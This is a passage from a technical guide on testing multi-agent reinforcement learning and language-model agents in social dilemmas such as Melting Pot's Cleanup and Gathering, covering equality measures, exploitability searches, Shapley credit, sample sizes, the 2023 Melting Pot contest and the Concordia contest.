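The equality formula requires non-negative returns, but fines or cleaning penalties can push them below zero. With returns of 6 and −4, the double sum is 20 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so equality is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. With returns of −6 and 4, the total is negative and equality is 3.5, which is above the value of 1 that represents perfect equality. If the total is zero, the formula is undefined.

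Published equality scores can be misleading. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the programs that one language model wrote at its first attempt had equality scores in Cleanup that ranged from −15.9 to 1.00 and averaged −3.06. A few extreme values can dominate such an average. A perfect score can also be misleading. One set of programs in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* had an equality of 1.00 because everyone cleaned and nobody ate, and its efficiency of −2.87 means that each agent lost an average of 287 points.

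Adding a constant to every return to remove negative values doesn't fix the equality measure, because the result depends on the constant. For returns of 6 and −4, adding 4 gives an equality of 0.5, and adding 14 gives 0.83. It is better to calculate equality from something that cannot be negative, such as apples eaten, and to report fines and the lowest individual return separately.

### Replacing one part of the test at a time

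Suppose a co-player earns little beside the tested agent. The tested agent may have exploited it, retaliated against it, got in its way through lack of skill or hit it by accident. A tester can separate these explanations by changing one part of the test at a time:

1. Run the tested agent with its usual co-player, and record both returns and the number of hits.
2. Put a reference agent in the tested agent's place. It should pick apples well and never fire. The difference in the co-player's return is the loss that the tested agent caused.
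3. Give the tested agent a co-player that never fires. Retaliation should stop, because nothing provokes it.
4. Remove the temptation, for example by making apples plentiful. Exploitation should stop, but accidents should continue.

The numbers in this example are invented. They are average apples per episode in a version of Gathering, and the hits are made by the agent in the first column.

| First agent | Co-player | Apples | First agent's return | Co-player's return | Hits |
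|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Usual (sometimes fires) | Scarce | 65 | 25 | 12 |
| Reference | Usual (sometimes fires) | Scarce | 44 | 54 | 0 |
| Tested | Never fires | Scarce | 70 | 22 | 12 |
| Reference | Never fires | Scarce | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tested | Never fires | Plentiful | 195 | 199 | 0 |
| Reference | Never fires | Plentiful | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With the usual co-player, the tested agent earns 21 more than the reference agent, and the co-player earns 29 less. Incompetence is a poor explanation, since the tested agent does better than a skilled picker. Retaliation doesn't explain the result either, because the agent just as often hits a co-player that never fires, earning 20 more while that co-player earns 28 less. The hits stop when apples are plentiful, whereas accidental shots should continue, so the remaining explanation is exploitation.

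If the hits had stopped in the third row, the tester should suspect retaliation and could check for it with a timed probe. If the tested agent had earned 20 and its co-player 75, with no hits, the tested agent would probably just be bad at picking apples.

Shooting that continues when apples are plentiful is harder to interpret. It may be accidental, or it may be a habit that a frozen agent learned when apples were scarce. Training a new copy with plentiful apples from the start helps tell these apart, because the new copy should not develop a habit that depended on scarcity.

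The size of the loss depends on the reference agent. One convenient choice is the tested agent with its beam disabled. It keeps its skill at picking, but may still waste time aiming.

The same comparison would clarify a result from Perolat and colleagues. They gave the beam to only one of 12 agents. It guarded a small territory, kept the apples there growing and earned more than the other 11, who stripped the rest of the map. The others might have stripped its territory too if it had not guarded it, so its higher return does not prove that it harmed them. Replacing it with a peaceful agent would show whether the others earn more without it.

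### Searching for a co-player that can exploit the agent

Replacing the tested agent shows how it affects others. To estimate how much others can exploit the agent, the tester trains a co-player against a frozen copy of it, as described earlier. A better co-player might gain more, so apart from luck in the measured episodes, the trained co-player's gain is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

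In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) attacked simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate, to check how much a search can miss. They compared a trained opponent with a search method designed for poker.

| Policy under attack | True value (big blinds per game) | Share found by trained opponent | Share found by poker search |
|---|---|---|---|
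| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |

Each method missed about a third of the weakness in one of the two policies, but for each policy the better method found nearly all of the weakness. This is a good reason to search with more than one method.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that learned to beat a version of a program saved early in the program's training, but the search failed completely against versions saved later. They think the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the method found a way to beat a strong program, but it relied on how computers score unfinished positions. Human players would have counted those games as wins for the program. Testers should therefore check how an exploit works before reporting its size. The searches also needed a lot of computing power,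 each using 68 specialised processors for a day.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a practical version of the procedure. It produces three opponents by different methods, keeps the strongest and averages the results over 1,000 episodes. It's safer to choose the strongest opponent on one set of episodes and measure its gain on another, because the highest of three noisy averages is likely to be high partly by luck.

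The strength of the search for attackers can also change how agents compare. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), agents produced by two methods looked less exploitable than an agent trained on recorded games when tested against weak attackers, but the difference was less clear against the strongest attackers found.

Testers sometimes attack a copy that takes less compute to run than the agent itself. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, a trained attacker scored at least 42% against six copies of a network that imitated the main agent. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%. According to the paper, the original agent is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitation.

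If a search finds no co-player that can exploit the tested agent, this is stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit when the same method, with the same budget, succeeds against an agent that the tester has deliberately made exploitable. In games with mixed rewards, the tester also has to check whether the co-player gains at the tested agent's expense. In Stag Hunt, for example, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, which harms nobody. To estimate the most damage a co-player could do, the tester can train a second co-player to minimise the tested agent's return.

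### Crediting the members of a team

When agents share a reward, individual returns may not show who contributed. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount that an agent adds to a team, taken over every order in which the members could join. If v(S) is the total that a team S earns and there are n agents, agent i's value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

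where the sum covers every team S that does not include i.

In the team of two Q-learners where one member earned almost nothing, suppose agent A earns 10 alone and agent B earns 0 alone. If they earn 10 together, B adds nothing whether it joins first or second, so its value is 0. If they earn 14 together because B's movements help A, B adds 0 when it joins first and 4 when it joins second. Averaged over the two orders, B's value is 2 and A's is 12. B's own return is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether B is idle or helping A.

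Comparing an agent's value with its return can also reveal that it takes from others. In the poor orchard described earlier, either player could pick all 20 apples alone, and the two together also pick 20, so each has a value of 10. A player that ends up with 18 apples has a return far above its value.

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) applied the method to trained agents. In a six-agent version of Commons Harvest, one agent had a value near zero. It wandered around without picking apples, and the group's total stayed at about 450 when the researchers removed it.

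A complete calculation needs a result for each of the 2ⁿ possible teams. With 1,000 episodes per team, that means 32,000 episodes for five agents and about a million for ten. Heuillet and colleagues reduced the cost by sampling. For each agent they drew M random teams and ran each with and without that agent, which takes 2Mn episodes. With M = 1,000 and five agents, the calculation took about ten hours on a six-core processor. At the same speed, the complete calculation for ten agents would take about six weeks. In a game with three identical predators, the sampled values differed from the complete ones by 5% on average. (The sampling has to follow the weights in the formula, for example by drawing a random joining order. Giving every team the same probability produces a different measure when there are more than two agents.)

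The tester also has to decide what an "absent" agent does. In Commons Harvest, the values changed by an average of 73 points when the absent agent copied the actions of a randomly chosen teammate instead of standing still. The values from copying a teammate and from moving at random differed by only about 20 points on average. Heuillet and colleagues prefer to make the absent agent stand still, because one that keeps moving can destroy patches of apples and lower the group's total. The values are averages over many episodes, so they can't be used to explain a single episode or action.

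### Defection that comes from training

Even when an agent clearly defects, the payoffs may be only part of the reason. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied how often agents explored during training by trying actions that looked worse. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used and trained a single neural network, which received only an agent's latest move and those of its neighbours as input.

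Agents explored by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated return and τ is a temperature. A higher temperature makes choices more random. The temperature fell over 95,000 training steps. The researchers then stopped all learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps, with 30 independent runs per setting.

Training with more exploration made agents cooperate less in the test, even when the payoffs were the same. The gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero. The effect remained after changes to the network's size, the learning algorithm's settings and the number of agents.

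The main results used a test temperature of 0.10, which leaves some randomness. If the two estimates differ by 0.05, an agent still picks the worse action 38% of the time. Weng and Lee therefore repeated the test with agents that always chose the action with the higher estimate, and cooperation again fell as training exploration increased. So the defection was in the learned policy and did not come from random moves during the test. (The appendix gives the temperature for this check as 1, which would make choices more random under the paper's own formula. The reported fall to low cooperation fits the written description better, since agents with nearly equal estimates would cooperate about half the time at a temperature of 1.)

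Weng and Lee attribute the fall in cooperation under increased exploration to the shared network, which has to combine experience from agents in different situations and at different stages of training. When they added the current temperature and training progress to the network's inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks also reduced the effect of strong exploration, but this is weaker evidence because those agents cooperated much less to begin with.

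The agents may instead have learned to defect because their neighbours explored heavily during training. Such neighbours act almost at random, so cooperating with them does not make them cooperate in return, and defecting earns more. The agents may then have kept defecting when their neighbours became more predictable. Training the learners with equally strong exploration, but with scripted co-players that reciprocate, would help to separate the two explanations.

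A tester can use the same approach on any agent that defects. If retraining with less exploration or separate networks restores cooperation while the payoffs stay the same, the training set-up was at least part of the cause. If the agent cooperates only after retraining in a world without the temptation to defect, the incentive is the likelier cause. Both can contribute, since the Prisoner's Dilemma always rewards defection in the short term and the training settings affect whether agents learn to cooperate anyway.

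### How many training runs and episodes

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes all chance events, can produce agents that behave differently. More test episodes give a more precise picture of each trained agent, but only more training runs show what the method usually produces. With k runs and m episodes per run, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_run²/k + σ_episode²/(km)),

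where σ_run is the spread between runs and σ_episode is the spread between episodes within a run. With invented spreads of 10 and 30 points, the results are:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 2.2 |

Thirty training runs with 20 test episodes each give a much better estimate than three runs with 1,000 each. This takes a fifth as many test episodes but ten times as many training runs.

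A common rule for how many runs a comparison needs is 16(σ/Δ)² per group, where σ is the spread between run averages and Δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference as large as the spread needs about 16 runs per group, and one half as large needs about 64. For a difference of twice the spread, the rule gives four runs, but four are too few to estimate the spread, so ten is a safer minimum.

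Small studies can leave a comparison undecided. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego made three runs per setting and tested each with five seeds. In Gathering, programs written by one language model had an average efficiency of 3.53 when the model saw all four social measures and 3.47 when it saw only the reward. The individual results in the first group ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

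Detecting rare harmful acts takes many episodes. If an agent harms nobody in n episodes, its true rate of harmful episodes could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. According to *Beyond the high score*, the Melting Pot contest ran 80 episodes for most entries and 20 for eight weaker ones. An agent that harms nobody in 80 episodes could still cause harm in up to 3.7% of episodes, and one that harms nobody in 20 could do so in up to 14%. These limits apply only to the trained agent that was tested, and another agent trained with the same method may behave differently.

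Agents in the same run are not independent, so Weng and Lee's 900 agents sharing one network count as one observation per run. In the replacement procedure, the tester can reduce noise by giving the tested agent and the reference agent the same starting positions and chance events, then averaging the differences. The tester should also choose the main measure in advance, because with 20 independent measures and a 5% significance threshold, at least one has a 64% chance of showing a significant difference by luck.

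## Judging whether a high score shows social competence

The 2023 Melting Pot contest is a well-documented case for judging what a high score shows, because its organisers compared the tested agents' returns with those of the unfamiliar co-players and described how the leading entries worked.

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that more than 600 people took part in the contest. Teams submitted agents for four substrates, including Cleanup and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma on a map. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries, and berries of the most common colour ripen fastest. In Territory, nine players earn rewards by claiming walls with a beam. They can also break walls and permanently remove each other from the game by shooting.

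Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios while building their agents. In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three entries, and the organisers ran these on 51 held-out scenarios, normally for 80 episodes each. A team's best entry decided its rank. Teams had already seen their scores on 12 of the held-out scenarios and then spent ten days adjusting their agents, so the held-out set was not entirely new to them.

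AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, published the scoring rule. A score of 1 matches the best of the Melting Pot 2.0 reference agents, and scores have no upper limit. The platform averages an entry's scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates, so a very high score in one can make up for a failure in another. For example, a team with scores of 2.4, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1 averages 1.15 and beats a team that scores 1.1 in all four.

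The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and they chose scenarios in which an agent could do both. But the score counted only the tested agents' return, as in the standard protocol.

Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1. The confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers left out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the episodes. The ranking therefore reliably ordered the teams by return.

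### The winning program

The winning team did not use machine learning. It wrote a separate program for each substrate:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The agents collect red objects (defection) and take green ones only when they see no red.
- **Cleanup.** The agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in the line pick apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner also switches to apples if it has seen no waste for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the water.
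- **Allelopathic Harvest.** The agents eat ripe berries, turn other berries red and shoot any green player that comes within range. (The team also submitted a version that prefers green.)
- **Territory.** The agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treat any neighbour that does not perform the same sequence as a stranger. Later they break through walls and attack strangers, making use of the delay before a stranger can fire again.

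The sequence in Territory lets group members recognize each other. A learning agent that has only met its own group has no reason to develop a test for strangers, but a programmer who has read the contest rules has reason to write one. Trivedi and colleagues write that they had expected learning agents not to exploit the difference between group members and strangers, and had not allowed for hand-written programs.

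Teams with high scores often left the strangers with low returns, and the problem was worst among the hand-written entries. All teams met the same strangers in the same scenarios, so differences between scenarios cannot explain this. In one recording, two tested agents shoot the only stranger and then share the territory.

The top two teams also did very badly in some substrates. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, used several measures of social welfare and made the final scenarios less similar to the public ones. Their follow-up contest used language-model agents.

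When Leibo and colleagues introduced Melting Pot, they wrote that solving it seemed to require agents that understand trust, generosity and forgiveness. The winning program contains no rule for any of these. Its developers improved it by watching it play and adjusting its rules, and much of the social insight in its behaviour therefore came from them. The program shows that an entry could come first without that understanding, but it does not refute the claim about a full solution, because it failed in some substrates and had plenty of room for improvement in most scenarios.

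### An ability for each demand

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which social abilities explained the scores. They used a measurement layout, a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its results on tasks with different demands.

The organisers had labelled every scenario with 16 yes-or-no demands, such as whether it requires reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues reduced these to seven: coping with prosocial newcomers, playing as a visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity. For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand j, and a single base chance ρ that applies whenever a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product

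Λ = Πⱼ [(1 − dⱼ)ρ + dⱼθⱼ],

where dⱼ is 1 if the scenario has demand j and 0 if it does not. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model multiplies the seven factors, a strong ability cannot fully make up for a weak one.

The paper's appendix gives these estimates for an entry from the winning team, Team 1, and one from Team 5.

| Estimate | Team 1 | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.803 |
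| Visitor | 0.974 | 0.635 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.678 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.705 |

In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, the model multiplies a team's reciprocity ability by its base chance to the sixth power. Team 1's expected score is 0.416 × 0.837⁶ = 0.14, and Team 5's is 0.705 × 0.803⁶ = 0.19. Other combinations give the following expected scores.

| Demands present | Team 1 | Team 5 |
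|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Visitor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Reciprocity and convention following | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Team 1 is ahead when there are no demands and when it plays as a visitor, while Team 5 is ahead when reciprocity matters. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely, with higher base chances for high-scoring entries and higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following for some lower-scoring ones. Entries differed little in their estimates for teaching, forgiveness or time pressure. They suggest that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

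### How much of the reanalysis holds up

The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success when no demands are present. Under the formula, however, the expected score in such a scenario is the base chance to the seventh power, so Team 1's 0.837 becomes 0.29. The exponent magnifies small differences in base chance. Team 1's base chance is 4% higher than Team 5's, but its expected score without demands is 34% higher.

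The formula also makes the abilities easy to misread, because a high ability may mean only that a demand does not lower a poor agent's score any further. Suppose an agent scores 0.1 in every scenario, whatever the demands. The model fits this best when the base chance and all seven abilities equal 0.1^(1/7), or about 0.72. The agent's estimated reciprocity would then be far above Team 1's 0.416, although the agent would score lower than Team 1 in scenarios that demand reciprocity (0.10 against 0.14).

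Similarly, an agent that scores 0.4 in every scenario would have a base chance of 0.88, higher than Team 1's, without specialising in anything. A high base chance is therefore weak evidence that an entry did well by avoiding social demands. Dividing an ability by the base chance is more informative, because it gives the factor by which the demand changes the expected score. For reciprocity, this factor is 0.50 for Team 1 and 0.88 for Team 5, so the demand halves Team 1's expected score but lowers Team 5's by 12%.

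The choice of demands raises further problems. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always appeared together in scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning. The authors kept one label from each group, so the estimate called "teaching" could equally be an estimate of sanctioning. Of the 13 remaining demands, they kept the seven that correlated negatively with the scores of the entries tested for 80 episodes, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. But if most entries found an easy way to exploit scenarios with a certain demand, their scores there would be high and the authors would drop that demand. The selection can therefore hide the kind of loophole that they wanted to find.

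Some of the remaining demands were rare, so the estimates of the corresponding abilities are uncertain. The model also leaves out the substrates, even though the demands are unevenly spread across them. Among the 22 public scenarios, the eight with reciprocating co-players are all in Cleanup or the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the final scenarios followed the same pattern, a low estimate for reciprocity could just mean that an entry played one of those two games badly. Trivedi and colleagues had included the substrates in an earlier analysis with fewer demands. In that analysis, Cleanup and Territory were among the three most useful features for predicting scores, and the winning team's estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma was among the worst.

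Tešić and colleagues interpreted an entry's profile only if the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores on test data. This rule excludes poorly fitting models, but it also excludes agents whose scores hardly depend on the demands, such as an excellent cooperator that did equally well everywhere.

The test data were also easier to predict than new scenarios would have been. The authors averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries, and then used 653 of the 816 results for training. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had results in both the training and test data. Good predictions may therefore show only that an entry repeats its earlier results in familiar scenarios. Treating the 16 blocks as separate evidence also makes the estimates look more precise than 51 scenarios justify.

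Two conclusions hold despite these objections. A higher rank does not imply better results under every social demand, as the comparison between Teams 1 and 5 illustrates, and the contest rewarded some uncooperative play. The best evidence for the second conclusion is the winner's code and the strangers' low returns, which do not depend on the model. It is much less certain that several learning-based entries also specialised in scenarios without social demands, because that suggestion rests mainly on their base chances. The individual ability profiles are best treated as hypotheses. A stronger analysis would include the substrates and predict the results of whole scenarios that the model had not seen.

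### Separating social skill from general skill

The winning program used a standard search method to find the shortest path to its targets. Good navigation raises an agent's return in almost any grid world, whether the agent cooperates or attacks. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo had objected to RoboCup Soccer for a similar reason.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which introduced measurement layouts, proposes comparing tasks with different demands. If an agent easily reaches visible rewards but fails when they are hidden, the cause is more likely to be poor tracking of hidden objects than poor navigation. For cooperation, a tester can build pairs of scenarios with the same map, starting positions and distances, and change only how the co-players respond. An agent that does well with unconditional cooperators but badly with reciprocators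 can evidently navigate the map.

Even then, "ability" may be the wrong word for some social traits. More navigation skill is nearly always better, but an agent can forgive too little or too much. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and model them separately from capabilities. Each task has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and an agent with propensity θ succeeds with probability

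P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)) / σ(ar)²,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), r is half the distance between the limits and a sets how sharply success falls off near them. Suppose a scenario suits agents with a forgiveness level between −1 and 1. With the paper's rule for a (about 2.7 here), an agent at 0 is certain to succeed, one at 1 succeeds 57% of the time and one at 2 only 7% of the time. The same happens on the other side, where an agent forgives too little.

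Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six families of language models that they had pushed towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities predicted it better than either did alone. The purpose-built tests were easy multiple-choice questions, so that a lack of capability would not hide a model's tendencies. These experiments do not show that the method works for agents acting over hundreds of steps in a shared world. Results may also not carry over between situations, since *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) reports that a propensity can help to predict behaviour in some domains and be irrelevant in others.

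### Checking the labels

A measurement layout depends on the designer's judgement about what each scenario requires, and that judgement can be wrong. For example, visiting unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma mainly rewards defection, as noted earlier, though it may look like a test of fitting in. Team 1's visitor ability of 0.974 may therefore partly reflect skill at exploiting its hosts.

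A tester can check a scenario's label by running scripted agents before the test. If the scenario demands reciprocity, a tit-for-tat agent should earn clearly more in it than an always-defect agent with the same movement skills. If the defector earns as much, the label is wrong, or at least the score doesn't measure what the label describes. The tester should also compare what the co-players earn alongside each scripted agent. These checks replace part of the designer's opinion with measurements, although someone still has to decide which scripts count as cooperative.

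That decision can matter a lot. In Cleanup, some contest agents cleaned just enough to get reciprocating strangers to take over, then only ate apples. One designer might call this clever coordination and another free riding. The disagreement is about values, so running more episodes will not settle it. Reporting each group's return and how much each agent cleaned at least lets readers apply their own standard.

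### Good behaviour that depends on incentives

An agent may cooperate only because cooperation earns it the most reward. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes testing this by increasing how much reward a tall agent loses when it helps a short one. If the tall agent keeps helping as the loss grows, its behaviour depends less on its own reward, but it may just be inflexible. To check for inflexibility, the test also needs to vary the loss in the same way for a morally neutral action.

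These invented results show how the control works.

| Agent | Helps at low cost | Helps at high cost | Neutral action at low cost | Neutral action at high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 90% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| C | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |

Agent A stops taking the neutral action when the penalty is high but continues to help, which suggests that its policy gives helping some special weight. Agent B seems to ignore penalties, and agent C helps only when the penalty is low. The paper reports results for helping but not for a neutral action, so its authors draw no conclusion about their agents' moral cognition. They think the tall agents probably wouldn't behave differently if the short agent were removed.

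It is reasonable to ignore an agent's motives if it behaves well in a test and will face the same incentives in use. A delivery robot that gives way because it is penalised for collisions is still safe to meet as long as the penalty remains. But testers often want to know what an agent will do when the incentives change, and they can't learn that from a test under one set of incentives.

Many policies can produce the same behaviour. An agent that cooperated in 1,000 episodes may be following a rule such as "cooperate only if the co-player can retaliate", and if every co-player in the test could retaliate, the tester would not see the agent defect. A claim about an agent's disposition should therefore state the conditions that the tester varied, for example "it kept cooperating when this meant giving up as much as three times the original amount of reward, with co-players that could and could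 not retaliate". Hand-written programs are easier to judge because anyone can read their rules, such as a rule to collect red objects.

### Whether scores predict cooperation with people

Agapiou and colleagues treat tests with unfamiliar co-players as a way to study human compatibility in simulation. Most of the evidence on whether such tests predict results with people comes from the cooking game Overcooked. An early study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), found that agents with excellent self-play scores did poorly when paired with a model of a human player.

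*ZSC-Eval* (2023) compared how five training methods ranked when their agents were paired with people and with three kinds of artificial partner. The first kind had learned by self-play, and the second imitated human players. For the third, the researchers trained many agents with extra rewards for particular actions, then selected a set that required very different responses. The table gives the correlation between the ranking with each kind of artificial partner and the ranking with people in two kitchen layouts, where 1 means the same order.

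| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitating humans | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The choice of partners clearly matters, but five methods are very few to compare, and a random ranking of them would reach a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. The figures for self-play partners also overstate agreement with the human ranking, because one weak method came last in every ranking. Without that method, the correlation in Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.80, so the self-play ranking of the other four methods is nearly the reverse of the human one.

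Newer evidence is more encouraging. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with varied partners in varied kitchens. Their method ranked first in three tests, which paired agents with partners from separate training runs, with imitations of human players and with 73 people. The people also rated its agents as the most adaptable. However, the other methods may rank differently across the tests, and the people played in only two layouts.

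Such comparisons are still uncommon. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) describe a study designed to compare rankings from human and artificial partners directly. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. They also train agents with artificial partners that have human-like reaction delays and miss small changes in speed and angle. Their preliminary evidence suggests that these partners play more like people than unrestricted agents do, but they have not yet run the study with people.

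None of the Overcooked or spacecraft studies can show whether a test predicts exploitation, because the players share their reward. Repeated games with mixed rewards are more relevant. *Cooperating with machines* reports that an algorithm called S# did well with other algorithms and established cooperation with people in five such games, where the people and the algorithm could exchange messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* adds that without messages, S# often failed to establish cooperation with people and cooperated far more with machines like itself. Testing S# only with other machines would therefore have overestimated how well it cooperates with people without messages.

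None of these studies tested Melting Pot contest entries with people or followed an agent from a test world into a deployed system, so a contest score is weak evidence of how an agent will do with people or in deployment. A tester who wants to use such scores to choose agents that will interact with people could start with a small study in which people play with three agents: one that scored well while its co-players also did well, one that scored well at their expense, and one that scored poorly. If people earn as little with the second agent as its artificial co-players did, that supports using the co-players' returns as a warning sign. If people learn to avoid or punish it, the artificial co-players were too easy to exploit, and the tester should replace them before relying on the scores.

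## Testing agents built on language models

A language model can play Gathering as soon as it is given the rules, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error must first learn the value of an apple. The language model can also talk to its co-players, and its training data usually includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat. This makes a test quicker to set up but harder to interpret, since a cooperative move may come from the payoffs, the wording of the prompt or strategies described in the training data.

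Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, but seldom in the environment later used to test them. One exception is *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), which trains small models on Melting Pot's Cleanup and Commons Harvest. Such training changes what the scores measure, from how a model already behaves to what it can learn in that environment. With or without this training, the model has the history of the game in its prompt, so it can adapt to a co-player during a game, as the frozen agents of Weis and colleagues did.

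Testers use language models in three main ways, and the scores measure different things.

| Set-up | What the model decides | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acts step by step in a grid world | One move at a time | Navigation and planning, mixed with how it treats others |
| Takes part in a described situation | What to say and which option to take | Social choices under that wording, with those co-players |
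| Writes a program that then plays | The rules that the agents will follow | Skill at planning and programming for a group |

### Acting step by step

In Guo and colleagues' language-model version of Cleanup, each of the five agents is a separate call to the same model. At every step, the model receives a text description of what its agent can see, the agent's score and the last 15 steps, and replies with one action. It can also make one edit to its own notes, and only the notes carry over to the next trial. The agents cannot talk to each other.

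A language model agent may score low only because it lost track of its position, so the solo run and the scripted apple-picker from earlier sections are still useful.

Speed is a bigger problem. An episode of 1,000 steps with five agents takes 5,000 calls to the model, so researchers shorten the games. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* uses 150-step episodes of Cleanup. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cuts the time a player stays frozen after a hit from 50 steps to 5. The shorter freeze can change the dilemma, because shooting a rival removes it for only a tenth as long. Leibo and colleagues' agents became less aggressive in Gathering when removals were short, and a language model that doesn't shoot in the shortened game may have little reason to. The tester should redraw the Schelling diagram for the shortened version before comparing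 results.

### The Concordia contest

The follow-up to the Melting Pot contest moved the test into situations described in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results of 25 teams. In Concordia, a program called the Game Master tells each agent what is happening, interprets what the agent tries to do and decides the outcome. There were five settings:

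- Friends with different tastes choose a pub.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Reality-show contestants talk before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority among unfamiliar co-players. The final round used 14 new scenarios.

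Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, such as code for memory and calculations. The contest therefore compared designs built on one model and didn't measure differences between models.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. This does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

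Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. The model also sometimes failed to produce relevant output. For both reasons, 0.426 is a poor estimate of what language models in general can do.

The organisers had told the teams they wanted agents that could find and carry out cooperative strategies. A good result shows that a team could build such an agent on request, but it does not show how the same model would behave if nobody had asked for cooperation.

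### Writing a program that plays

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs to control ten agents in Gathering and Cleanup. Each model wrote a program, saw its results and revised it, three times. In some runs, the model saw only the average return per agent. In others, it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. Gallego told the models to maximise the return per agent in both cases.

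The table gives the results with the return alone, followed by those with all the measures.

| Game and model | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 → 3.53 | 0.72 → 0.84 | 403 → 453 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 → 4.59 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 503 → 503 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 → 1.37 | −0.47 → 0.09 | 233 → 295 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 → 2.75 | 0.13 → 0.54 | 386 → 433 |

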